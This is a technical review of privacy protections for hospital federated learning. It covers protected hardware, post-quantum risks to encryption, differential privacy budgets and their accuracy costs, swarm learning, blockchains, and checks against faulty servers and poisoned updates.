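The encrypted run took 17.7 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for the unencrypted one. Encrypting and decrypting took only about 0.02 seconds per round, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds. The larger messages may explain some of the remaining difference, but a run with added noise and no encryption took almost as long, so most of the delay probably came from the software or the sites' modest rented machines. With the 11-weight model, encryption caused no measurable slowdown.

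### Protected hardware

In a trusted execution environment, the server decrypts the updates only inside an area of the processor that the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts whatever this area writes to memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operating system and the administrators can read only encrypted data.

A hospital also needs to know that the program in the protected area averages the updates and doesn't copy them. It checks this through attestation, which works like this:

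1. The hospitals read the averaging program, agree on it, and calculate its digital fingerprint.
2. The server loads the program into the protected area. The chip calculates the fingerprint of what was loaded and signs it with a key tied to that chip.
3. Each hospital checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If they match, the hospital opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area and sends its update.

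Protected hardware is much more flexible than homomorphic encryption. Updates stay close to their normal size, arithmetic runs at nearly normal speed, and the program can do things that are awkward under encryption, such as comparing updates and rejecting a suspicious one. But attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe, so the hospitals still need people who can read the code.

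Hospitals that rely on protected hardware have to trust the chip maker instead of the server's operator. The maker has to design the chip without serious flaws, keep its signing keys secret, and refuse to certify fakes. A large chip maker has no particular interest in one hospital's patients, which makes it a better party to trust than a rival hospital. But a flaw in a popular chip affects every network that uses it, and a hospital can't inspect the chip as it can inspect code.

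Researchers published physical attacks in 2025 that broke such protections, and chip makers say the technology is not designed to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. This is a problem for hospitals because the server's owner has that access. Protected hardware is therefore more convincing when the operator rents a machine in a large cloud provider's data centre than when it keeps the server on its own premises. The operator cannot touch the rented machine, and the provider's technicians have little reason to attack it.

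A network can also use both technologies, for instance by keeping a key authority's key inside protected hardware. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls cryptography combined with secure hardware the most powerful tool for protecting digital life. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer, but she also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

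### Traffic recorded today

Patient data stay sensitive for decades. Someone diagnosed with HIV at 20 can still lose a job over it at 50, and genetic data also concern the patient's children. An attacker who can't decrypt a hospital's traffic today can store it and wait for a better method, so the encryption has to stay secure for about a patient's lifetime.

All the protections so far are exposed to an attacker who stores encrypted data now and decrypts it once the encryption can be broken. Secure aggregation usually relies on Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which a large quantum computer could break. Anyone who had recorded all the messages could then recreate the masks and read every update. Connections to protected hardware that use the same kind of key agreement are also vulnerable. With homomorphic encryption, the server's operator doesn't need to intercept anything, because the hospitals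 send it the ciphertexts and can't verify that it deletes them.

Standards bodies have responded to the threat of quantum computers with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand them. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that engineers are upgrading key agreement before digital signatures because data intercepted now could be decrypted later. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, the new US standard for key agreement, so a hospital network can reasonably require it.

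On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm. They said the findings don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are switching their own systems to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

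On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate result that bears more directly on homomorphic encryption. It is a theoretical quantum attack on a family of mathematical problems that includes some versions of Ring-LWE, the problem CKKS relies on for its security. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, took the result to mean that Ring-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though the attack seemed impractical to him. He was more cautious in a later update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The computation the attack needs also rises very steeply with the number of structured blocks in the problem, so its effect on encryption may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth.

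CIRG, a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack is far beyond practical reach against the US standards. The assessment doesn't cover homomorphic encryption, where the result could differ because the attack's advantage grows with the size of each block, which is 256 in the US standards and 8,192 in the Swedish heart study. This doesn't make CKKS breakable, and the attack would still need a very large quantum computer. But until specialists have worked out how much computation the attack would need against the settings a hospital uses, the hospital shouldn't rely on older assurances that such encryption is safe against quantum computers, like the one in Brännvall, Linge and Östman's *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*.

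CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace any one scheme quickly. A hospital network can combine schemes by sending its homomorphic ciphertexts over a connection with its own post-quantum protection. An eavesdropper would have to break both layers, but the server's operator would have to break only the homomorphic encryption.

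Hospitals should also destroy their keys when a project ends. If decryption needs every share of a split key, a single hospital can make the old ciphertexts unreadable by deleting its share. With one shared key, every hospital has to delete its copy, including the backups. Deleting keys doesn't help if someone breaks the encryption itself, but any noise a hospital added to an update before encrypting it would still be in the decrypted update.

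## Differential privacy and the noise it adds

Masks and encryption hide a hospital's update from the server, but anyone who receives the finished model can still search it for traces of individual patients. Differential privacy limits what they can learn about any one patient, whatever attack they use, by adding random noise during training. The noise also makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends mainly on the number of patients, who adds the noise and how strict the limit is.

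### The definition

A training method M, including its noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, O is any set of possible results, Pr is the probability of getting a result in that set, and e is about 2.718. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means a stronger limit.

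The limit also covers whatever people do with the model. Suppose the smoker's insurer would have a 2% chance of raising her premium to $200 if the model were trained without her record. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, taking part can raise that chance to 5.4% at most.

A network should set the allowance δ far below one divided by the number of patients, because a program that published one randomly chosen record out of 10,000 in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001.

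### What ε means for an attacker

An attacker who wants to know whether a patient's record was in the training data starts with some odds. If δ is zero, nothing the attacker sees can multiply those odds by more than e^ε. The attacker's certainty can therefore rise to at most the following:

| ε | Odds multiplied by up to | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
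| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These limits cover the worst case, in which the attacker may know every other record and gets the most revealing result possible. Real training often protects patients better than ε alone suggests. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examined a published training run with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Based on those two numbers alone, an attack that wrongly flags 10% of non-members might catch more than 99.9% of members. A full analysis of the noise showed that no such attack could catch more than 61%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 86% of the flags from an attack that reached this limit would be right.

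Budgets are also hard to compare when δ differs. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, noise that gives ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects patients better than noise that gives ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They recommend replacing both numbers with a single one, μ, which describes the whole trade-off between an attacker's hits and false alarms. μ also sets a limit on reconstruction. At μ = 1, or ε of about 4, an attacker with a 1% chance of reconstructing a record without the model would have at most a 9% chance with it.

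### How private training works

Abadi and colleagues published the standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, in 2016. At each training step, the computer does the following:

1. It picks a random batch, giving every patient the same chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each patient in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is above a fixed limit, it shrinks the whole gradient to that limit.
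4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the sum, and divides by the expected batch size.
5. It adjusts the weights and records how much of the budget the step used.

The 71-year-old with a creatinine of 2.1 had a gradient of 21.3, 0.63 and 0.3, which has a length of about 21.3. Clipping with a limit of 1 shrinks the numbers to about 0.9995, 0.0296 and 0.0141. Clipping alone does not hide the age or creatinine, because dividing the first two numbers by the third still gives 71 and 2.1. If noise with a typical size of 1 happens to add 0.40, −1.10 and 0.70, the server receives 1.40, −1.07 and 0.71, and the same division gives an age of 2 and a creatinine of −1.5.

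In a batch of 512 patients, the clipped gradients can add up to a length of 512 if they all point the same way, while the noise in each number of the sum stays at about 1. The noise therefore hides most of what is peculiar to one patient without obscuring the patterns that patients share.

Every weight gets its own noise, so the noise harms large models more. For the digit-reading network with 199,210 weights, the noise has a total length of about 446, the square root of the number of weights. That is almost as long as the largest possible signal from the 512 patients.

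Developers also have to replace batch normalization layers, which rescale data using a batch's average, because they mix patients together so that each patient's gradient cannot be clipped separately. Replacing these layers also stops the hospital from sending their stored averages, which help attackers reconstruct images.

### Keeping account of the budget

Each training step reveals a little more about the patients. A hospital that takes 18 steps in each of 50 rounds takes 900 steps. If each step has a privacy loss of ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 90, which is practically no protection. But the noise is very unlikely to favour the attacker at every step. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter rule of thumb, which multiplies the privacy loss of one step by the square root of the number of steps. The total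 is then 30 × 0.1 = 3.

Once training ends, people can make as many ordinary queries to the model as they like without using more of the privacy budget. Mohammadi and colleagues explain this correctly in their account of the theory, although their discussion suggests otherwise. Further training on the same patients does use more of the budget.

The same noise protects patients less well in a small hospital, because each patient is in a larger share of the training batches. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of HIV risk on survey data from men in 13 European cities and calculated each city's privacy budget, ε, separately. At one noise level, the smallest city, with 59 men in the training data, had an ε of 92.9. With the same settings, ε would have been 20.4 for a city with 1,000 men and 5.2 for one with 10,000.

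The privacy budget covers only the calculations that include noise. Rahman and colleagues note that theirs leaves out, among other things, the number of participants in each city, the proportion with HIV, and the common figures used to put everyone's data on the same scale. Hospitals in most networks share some of these figures too.

Mistakes in the software can also weaken the protection. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports an audit of several published implementations. On datasets of up to about 1,000 records, every implementation protected people less well than its developers claimed. At 60,000 records, one came close to the claimed protection, but at least three still fell noticeably short. Many hospitals' datasets are closer in size to the smaller datasets in the audit.

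### Who adds the noise

Suppose 16 hospitals want to know how many of their admissions last year involved a rare complication. The true total is 200. One admission can change the total by at most 1, which is called the sensitivity. For budgets below 1, a standard formula gives the amount of noise needed, measured as a standard deviation:

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this is 1 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 9.7. The noise on the total depends on who adds it:

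| Who adds the noise | Noise from each hospital | Noise on the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trusted server, once | 0 | 9.7 |
| Each hospital, the full amount | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| The hospitals together, under secure aggregation | 2.4 | 9.7 |

Independent noise partly cancels, so 16 full amounts add up to only √16 = 4 times one amount. With noise of 9.7, the published total would lie between 190 and 210 about two-thirds of the time. Noise of 38.8 would widen that range to between 161 and 239.

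If the server adds the noise, it first receives every hospital's true number. The noise then protects patients from people who see the result, but not from the server's operator or an intruder. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) makes the same objection to such designs.

If each hospital adds the full amount of noise, its patients stay protected even if the server and all the other hospitals collude. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) defines this arrangement for patients who trust their own hospital but nobody else. The guarantee holds even when a malicious server alters the model, because clipping limits each patient's gradient whatever model produced it. But the hospital has to clip the gradients and add the noise using code it trusts.

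Splitting the noise among the hospitals makes the total as accurate as it would be with a trusted server, as long as the masks work. If the masks fail, the server sees a hospital's number with noise of only 2.4, and ε for its patients rises from 0.5 to about 2. Protection also weakens if hospitals collude, because they can subtract their own noise from the total, or if a hospital drops out, because its noise is then missing. To keep full protection with as few as 12 honest hospitals still connected, each hospital should add noise of 9.7 / √12 = 2.8. The total then carries noise of about 11.2 when all 16 take part, still far less than the 38.8 it would carry if each added the full 9.7.

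Sharing the noise among hospitals works best when each hospital sends one sum of clipped gradients per round. If a hospital takes 18 local steps before reporting, a patient's record influences the first step and, through the changed weights, all the later ones. That influence is hard to limit without adding the full noise at every step. A network that shares the noise may therefore need many more rounds.

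### One record, one patient or one hospital

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but a record may be a single scan, everything about a patient, or a whole hospital's data. In the example, these choices lead to very different amounts of noise at the same ε of 0.5:

| What the guarantee protects | Largest change to the total | Noise needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One admission | 1 | 9.7 |
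| One patient with up to 5 such admissions | 5 | 48 |
| One hospital with up to 60 such admissions | 60 | 581 |

A privacy guarantee for single records can give almost no protection to a patient who has many. If ε is 1 per scan and δ is 0, the total ε for a patient with ten scans can reach 10. An attacker who starts out 50% certain that she took part could then become more than 99.99% certain, compared with 73% at an ε of 1. Google's reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic had an ε of 2.64 per person per day, according to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025). Over 30 days, simple addition gives a total ε of about 79.

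To protect each patient rather than each scan, a hospital has to combine all of a patient's scans into one gradient before clipping it. If she has records at several hospitals, they have to split the clipping limit. *ULDP-FL* (2023) does this by giving each hospital a weight for each patient, so two hospitals could each allow her half the usual influence. But the hospitals first need to know which patients they have in common, which is also sensitive information.

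Protecting a hospital's whole dataset would hide its caseload from competitors as well as its patients' records. Protecting each participant's whole dataset makes sense for phones, since a phone usually holds one person's data and the noise is small compared with the total from a million phones. With 16 hospitals, noise of 581 on a total of 200 makes the result useless. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) argues that networks of institutions should instead protect each person in the records, which seems right for most hospital networks. A hospital that joins such a network should then accept that differential privacy doesn't guarantee its caseload will stay hidden.

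### Accuracy on medical data

The HIV study is the most useful recent test of federated training with noise, because it kept the 13 cities as separate participants and reported the budgets it actually reached. By a conventional rule, its noise levels should have given an ε between about 1 and 8. The true figures for the worst-protected city were between 22 and 224. Rahman and colleagues then added enough noise to reach smaller budgets:

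| Training | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Local training, no noise | 0.565 |
| Federated, no noise | 0.628 |
| Federated, ε = 224 | 0.650 |
| Federated, ε = 22 | 0.629 |
| Federated, ε = 8 | 0.553 |
| Federated, ε = 4 | 0.524 |

The model with the largest privacy budget beat the one without noise because clipping happened to help. At ε = 8, the federated model was no better than models each city trained alone. The share of HIV cases it caught also ranged from 12% to 73% across five runs that differed only in their random numbers. Rahman and colleagues conclude that training did not achieve both useful accuracy and a meaningful privacy guarantee in this group.

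The study also shows how easily researchers can blame the noise for poor results that have another cause. An earlier version reported that private training did little better than guessing, even at large privacy budgets. The cause was a step size that was too small, which made training with clipping but no noise just as bad.

Larger datasets and better starting weights help a great deal. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained on each dataset separately, without federation. The average AUC was as follows:

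| Starting weights | No noise | ε up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Trained on unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Trained on other patients' chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| The same X-rays, but with noise (ε = 7.93) | 0.844 | 0.772 |

The most accurate model started from weights trained without noise on other patients' X-rays, so those patients have no privacy guarantee. The last row shows that protecting them too lowers accuracy, but the model is still more accurate than those that start from weights trained on everyday photographs or web images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues roughly halved the remaining loss of accuracy on the two datasets where they tried training only a small add-on to the model, which leaves fewer weights to receive noise.

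Smaller federated tests point the same way, though their budgets are harder to compare:

- A model in *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) had an accuracy of 81.7% at ε = 1 and 85.7% at ε = 16.
- *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports that fixed noise added by each site clearly hurt accuracy, and that adapting the noise to each weight and stage of training recovered 5 to 7 percentage points.
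- Haj Fares and Saad added noise to their masked updates from blood-cell images. With 10 simulated hospitals, accuracy fell only from 98.11% to 97.78%. They give an ε of 6 but don't explain how they counted it over 50 rounds, so the real protection may be weaker.

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and found that models usually stayed useful at an ε of about 10 but often lost a lot of accuracy at an ε of about 1. The results vary widely by type of data. In one study of abdominal CT scans, the AUC was 0.997 without noise and 0.993 at ε = 8. In a study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and 43% at ε = 3.

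### Small groups of patients

Noise can do the most damage to predictions for patients with rare conditions. Suppose 1,000 patients in a dataset have a common disease and 10 have a rare one. With a clipping limit of 1, the common-disease group can contribute up to 1,000 to the summed gradient for a weight, and the rare-disease group up to 10. Noise of 9.7 barely affects the larger contribution but can cancel the smaller one. Clipping can add to the problem because a model tends to make larger errors on unusual patients, which produce larger gradients that clipping then shrinks.

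Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a small ε prevents any one patient's record from greatly changing the model. If only one patient has a certain disease, the model cannot learn to recognise it from her record. A private model can therefore learn least from the patients whom attackers can most easily expose. A rare-disease network can avoid this only by finding more patients.

The evidence on larger groups is mixed. In the X-ray study, the models did worst on patients over 70. With the best starting weights, adding enough noise for an ε of at most 1 widened the average gap between the best and worst age groups from 3.9 to 4.4 points of AUC (on a scale of 100), a small change compared with the overall loss of 5.1 points. The gap shrank for models that started from random weights, but only because they did badly for everyone.

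Only five of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed examined whether the noise harms some groups of patients more than others. One, on speech disorders, found that it did so for some age groups. Another found that the loss in performance depended on how hard the diagnosis was, not on the size of the group. Rahman and colleagues saw no clear effect on differences between cities, but four of the 13 cities had fewer than ten men with HIV in the test data, so they could easily have missed an effect. A hospital should test the model separately on its own small groups, since a good average result is weak evidence that it works for them.

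### The dispute over very large budgets

Many projects use large privacy budgets (ε) because small ones require more noise. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that treats an ε of up to 1 as strong protection. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) defends an ε of about 13.4 and calls the range from 10 to 15 a widely accepted "sweet spot". That range is too high, because at 13.4 the definition of differential privacy allows an attacker's odds to grow about 660,000-fold.

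*Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) makes the boldest case for large privacy budgets. It argues that the usual analysis assumes an attacker who already has the patient's image, and that such an attacker has little reason to attack the model. It also tests what it calls a realistic attacker, a malicious server that chooses the model's design and asks for batches of one image but doesn't know what the images look like. The results for 10,015 skin images follow, with accuracy given as a correlation where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

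| ε | Accuracy | Theoretical limit on images recovered | Images the server recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.37 | 1.2% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.43 | 22% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.52 | 100% | 0% |
| No noise | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |

With a privacy budget (ε) of a billion, the noise did not measurably reduce accuracy and still stopped the attack. Results were similar for 131 liver scans, where an ε of 20 left the model almost unable to outline tumours but an ε of a billion did not impair it. Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without noise.

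Critics argue that a large privacy budget (ε) guarantees almost nothing. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) says that the formal guarantee "fades away" as ε grows. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* warns that developers may use the label "differential privacy" to suggest protection that their large budgets don't provide. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues instead that ε is easy enough to interpret and that developers already have sufficient guidance for choosing it.

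The example of the 71-year-old supports both sides. The noise for the skin images at ε = 1 billion had a size of about 0.02. The last number in her clipped gradient is 0.0141, so even this little noise makes the division unreliable. But a malicious server that gets 900 updates from her record alone, all calculated with the same model, can average them, which cuts the noise to 0.02 / 30, or about 0.0007. Division then gives her age to within about 3 years and her creatinine to within about 0.1. A hospital could prevent this by refusing tiny batches and repeated models, but then her protection would come from those precautions rather than from the privacy budget. A small ε limits what the server can learn even from all 900 updates together.

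Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may come closer to the theoretical limit, and they warn against using arbitrarily large privacy budgets. The attacker they treat as realistic is weaker than some real attackers, who might have an image generator trained on similar scans. They also consider membership inference of little practical importance. That is hard to accept for a model trained only on patients with HIV, because membership reveals the diagnosis.

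When a small privacy budget would make the model useless, adding a little noise is still better than adding none, because it barely reduces accuracy and defeats some of the strongest known attacks. But this protection has only been shown in tests and is not guaranteed. A hospital network that relies on it should name the attacks it tested, and its hospitals should choose their other protections as if the noise weren't there.

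## Replacing the server or checking its work

Masks, encryption and noise limit what a server's operator can learn about patients, but they don't make the operator combine the updates correctly. The argument that a hospital can join without trusting the server depends on the server doing only what the hospitals ask. Hospitals that don't want to rely on that can train without a server or check its results. A check can show that the server added the updates correctly, but not whether the operator kept a copy of an update and studied it, so hospitals still have to hide their updates.

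### Training without a server

In the simplest peer-to-peer design, every hospital sends its update to every other hospital and calculates the average itself. Twelve hospitals then send 132 updates per round. With a server, they would send 12 updates and get back 12 copies of the model. Without a server, no single organisation controls the average, and the other hospitals can carry on if one hospital's computer fails.

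Swarm learning can work with fewer messages. It still uses a server, as *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out, but the members elect one of their own as the server and rotate the role. After each round of local training, the current leader merges the members' weights, and everyone continues from the result. A blockchain, a shared record that the members keep copies of, tracks who belongs to the network and whose turn it is to lead.

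*Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021) introduced swarm learning and gave the first large demonstration of it. For three of the four disease groups, the data were transcriptomes, which record the activity of thousands of genes in a blood sample.

| Disease | Data | Swarm model compared with others |
| --- | --- | --- |
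| Leukaemia | Samples from more than 12,000 people | Better than local training, close or equal to pooled training |
| Tuberculosis | 1,999 samples | Better than local training, equal to or slightly better than pooled training |
| COVID-19 | Two sets, of 2,143 and 2,400 samples | Better than local training at sites with few cases, equal to pooled training |
| Lung disease | 95,831 chest X-rays | Better than local training |

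Dividing the tuberculosis data among six sites instead of three made each site's own model worse but not the swarm model. In a test with COVID-19 samples from six European centres, a model trained at one centre failed on patients from the others, while the swarm model succeeded.

These results are good evidence for combining hospitals' models but little evidence for removing the server, because an average is the same whoever calculates it. They also don't show that hospitals could run a swarm, because Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues simulated up to 32 sites on two machines from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplies the swarm software and employed some of the authors. The researchers promise "complete data confidentiality", but their experiments measured accuracy, not what could be learned about patients from the exchanged weights.

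Later tests used separate machines. In *Swarm learning for decentralized artificial intelligence in cancer histopathology*, Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues (2022) gave each of three computers one group of patients with colorectal cancer: 661 from Northern Ireland, 2,448 from Germany and 632 mostly from the United States. The models predicted a tumour's genetic features from images of stained tissue. For a mutation in the gene *BRAF*, the best swarm model had an AUC of 0.774 on British patients, compared with 0.757 for pooled training and 0.707 to 0.736 for local training. For a second feature, the swarm matched pooled training but did no better than a model trained only on the large German group, so a hospital with thousands of its own cases may gain little by joining.

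Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, trained a model by swarm learning across sites in Dresden, Zurich and Cambridge to detect breast cancer on MRI scans. The model had an AUC of 0.807 on patients from Aachen and 0.821 on patients from Athens, compared with 0.743 and 0.729 for the best local model. The network was real and international but small, and the Dresden site used a public American dataset rather than its own patients' records.

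### More organisations see the updates

With an ordinary server, one organisation sees every update, whereas in a swarm the updates go to a leader that keeps changing. If 12 hospitals take turns leading over 50 rounds, each leads about four times and sees the other 11 hospitals' updates each time. Hospitals usually train on the same patients in every round, so four updates from a hospital may reveal nearly as much about its patients as all 50. In the colorectal study, every computer sent its weights to all the others anyway.

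In that study, the computers also exchanged weights after only four batches and the network began with a linear layer, both of which make updates easier to invert. An attacker who succeeded would get numerical summaries of the tissue images, not the images themselves. Saldanha and colleagues say they did not investigate differential privacy.

Another hospital may also recognise patients it has treated, and the Swedish regulator's concern was disclosure between providers. Members of a swarm can avoid most of this disclosure by masking their updates so that the leader sees only the sum. Swarm learning therefore adds to secure aggregation rather than replacing it.

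Removing the server still leaves some central control with whoever writes the program that every site runs, and a flaw in that program affects all the hospitals at once. The colorectal study, the breast study and *SwarmMAP*, a study of single-cell data, all used HPE's software, which includes the company's own licence management. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the ODELIA project set out to build an open-source alternative. The breast study used data gathered for ODELIA but ran on HPE's software.

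The 2021 design admits only members authorised in advance. This keeps out fake participants, but the hospitals still have to agree on who authorises members.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a list of records, grouped into blocks, that every member copies. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old record changes all the later fingerprints, and the other members can detect the change. The members can also store small programs, called smart contracts, that run the same way on every copy, for example to choose the next leader.

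A ledger gives the network a history that no single member can rewrite. Veerapaneni and Delhibabu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy intelligent rooms* that ordinary federated learning keeps no verifiable record of who sent which update or whether the server combined them honestly. They also note that a ledger doesn't stop anyone from sending a corrupted update, though it helps the other members trace the update afterwards and return to an earlier model.

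A blockchain doesn't hide the hospitals' updates by itself, and it can leave them more exposed. *Securing Federated Learning With Blockchain in the Medical Field* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a review of 111 papers, describes designs that store the updates on the ledger. Every member then has a permanent copy of every update and can attack it later with methods that don't exist yet. Permanent records also make it hard to correct mistakes or honour a patient's request for deletion. The breast MRI network avoided much of this by recording only information about the synchronisation on its ledger.

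Wang and colleagues also warn that members can still collude or infer patients' details from the weights, and that blockchains are slow and expensive. Even blockchains with restricted membership can take several seconds per block. Over 50 rounds that adds only a few minutes, so delay is probably a bigger problem for wearable devices than for hospitals. The weak evidence is more worrying, as none of the 23 medical systems graded for maturity in the review is in clinical use. By its ratings, seven are concepts, ten are prototypes and six have reached preclinical testing.

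A dozen hospitals that already know each other could get most of the benefit of a blockchain from an ordinary log, if they sign every entry and each keep a copy. A blockchain makes more sense when members come and go or can't agree on who may write to the log.

### Catching a server that leaves a hospital out

Many networks will keep their server because it is simpler to run. In the example of federated averaging, hospitals A, B and C returned 0.40, 0.60 and 0.55 for one weight, and the correct average was 0.55. If the server leaves out hospital A, which has 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, the average becomes 5,100 / 9,000, or about 0.567. Hospital A can't tell that this is wrong because it doesn't know what B and C sent.

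An operator might do this to harm a competitor, or because the model scores better without A's unusual patients. The model would then probably work worse for those patients, and A would likely blame differences between the hospitals' data.

The most direct check is to repeat the addition. With the simpler masking protocols, each hospital can sign its masked update and send it to all the others, because the masks hide the contents. Each hospital then adds up the masked updates and compares its total with the server's, though hospitals that do this hardly need the server. With 12 hospitals, each would download about 9 megabytes per round for the digit-reading network and more than 300 megabytes for the prostate model, which has 7.4 million weights.

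Commitments need much less traffic. A commitment is a number that ties a hospital to its update without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. Take the three hospitals that hold 5, 7 and 9, and suppose everyone knows the numbers 2, 3 and 47. To commit to its 5, A picks a random number, 3, and calculates 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. It divides this by 47 and publishes the remainder, 18. The others do the same:

| Hospital | Value | Random number | Commitment |
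| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| C | 9 | 13 | 8 |

The hospitals mask both their values and their random numbers, so the server learns only the two totals, 21 and 20, and announces them. Each hospital then multiplies the three commitments to get 4,032, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 47. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so 2²¹ × 3²⁰ must leave the same remainder, and it does. If the server leaves A out, it announces 16 and 17. Those give a remainder of 36, so every hospital can see that the total is wrong.

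With numbers this small, the server could search for a false total that passes the check. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find such a total without a large quantum computer. The hospitals also have to exchange their commitments directly or sign them. Otherwise, the server could leave out both A's update and A's commitment.

One commitment can cover a whole update by using a different public number for each weight. It takes up about 32 bytes regardless of the model's size, but computing it requires one exponentiation per weight. At roughly 50 microseconds each, that takes about 10 seconds for the digit-reading network and 6 minutes for the prostate model. Standard shortcuts make it many times faster.

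Commitments don't settle every dispute. The server can claim that one hospital's update never arrived, and the other hospitals may not be able to tell who is lying. Rules for combining updates are also harder to check when they involve more than addition. The server would have to supply a cryptographic proof of the whole calculation, which takes far more computing, or run the program in protected hardware that can attest to which program ran.

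### Poisoned updates

A server that adds everything correctly still produces a bad model if one of the updates is false. Suppose hospital A wants the weight to be 0.90 instead of 0.55. It has only a tenth of the patients, but it can send 3.9 instead of 0.40:

0.1 × 3.9 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.39 + 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.90.

Hospital A could also lie about how many patients it has. If it sends 0.90 and claims 100,000 patients, the average becomes about 0.87. Secure aggregation hides this lie too, because the server receives only the total number of patients. A network can prevent it by agreeing on each hospital's count, or at least a maximum, before training starts.

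An attacker can also poison the model by training on false data, and a hospital can do so by accident. If one laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre while the others use milligrams per decilitre, it will record 186 where they would record 2.1. Among hospitals with contracts and reputations to protect, such mistakes are probably much more common than sabotage. But sabotage can be harder to notice, because the attacker can target a few patients without lowering the model's average accuracy. Veerapaneni and Delhibabu give the example of a system that monitors hospital rooms and misses falls by one group of patients.

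The usual defence is to compare the updates. If A sends 3.9, the median of the three values is 0.60, and it would stay there if A sent an even higher number. The swarm software from 2021 can merge weights by their median. Wang and colleagues describe one system in which a committee filters out suspicious updates and another in which members vote on each update. The European Union briefing suggests looking for statistical anomalies in individual updates, or testing whether the shared model improves when the server includes a particular hospital.

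All these defences conflict with secrecy. The masks that hide patients' data also hide false updates. Computing a median requires each hospital's separate values, and a committee that reads every update is another group of people the hospital has to trust. Testing the model with and without one hospital reveals that hospital's update to anyone who subtracts one model from the other.

### Checking updates without seeing them

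Hospitals receive the combined model anyway, so the easiest compromise is to test it. *Simplified Swarm Learning Framework for Robust and Scalable Diagnostic Services* (2025) describes a peer-to-peer system without a blockchain, in which each participant accepts a merged model only if it passes a validation threshold of 80%. Such a test would catch crude poisoning but not reveal who was responsible. The choice of measure also matters, because if 2% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 98% accurate. A model altered by a targeted attack could also pass, unless somebody tests it on the patients the attack affects.

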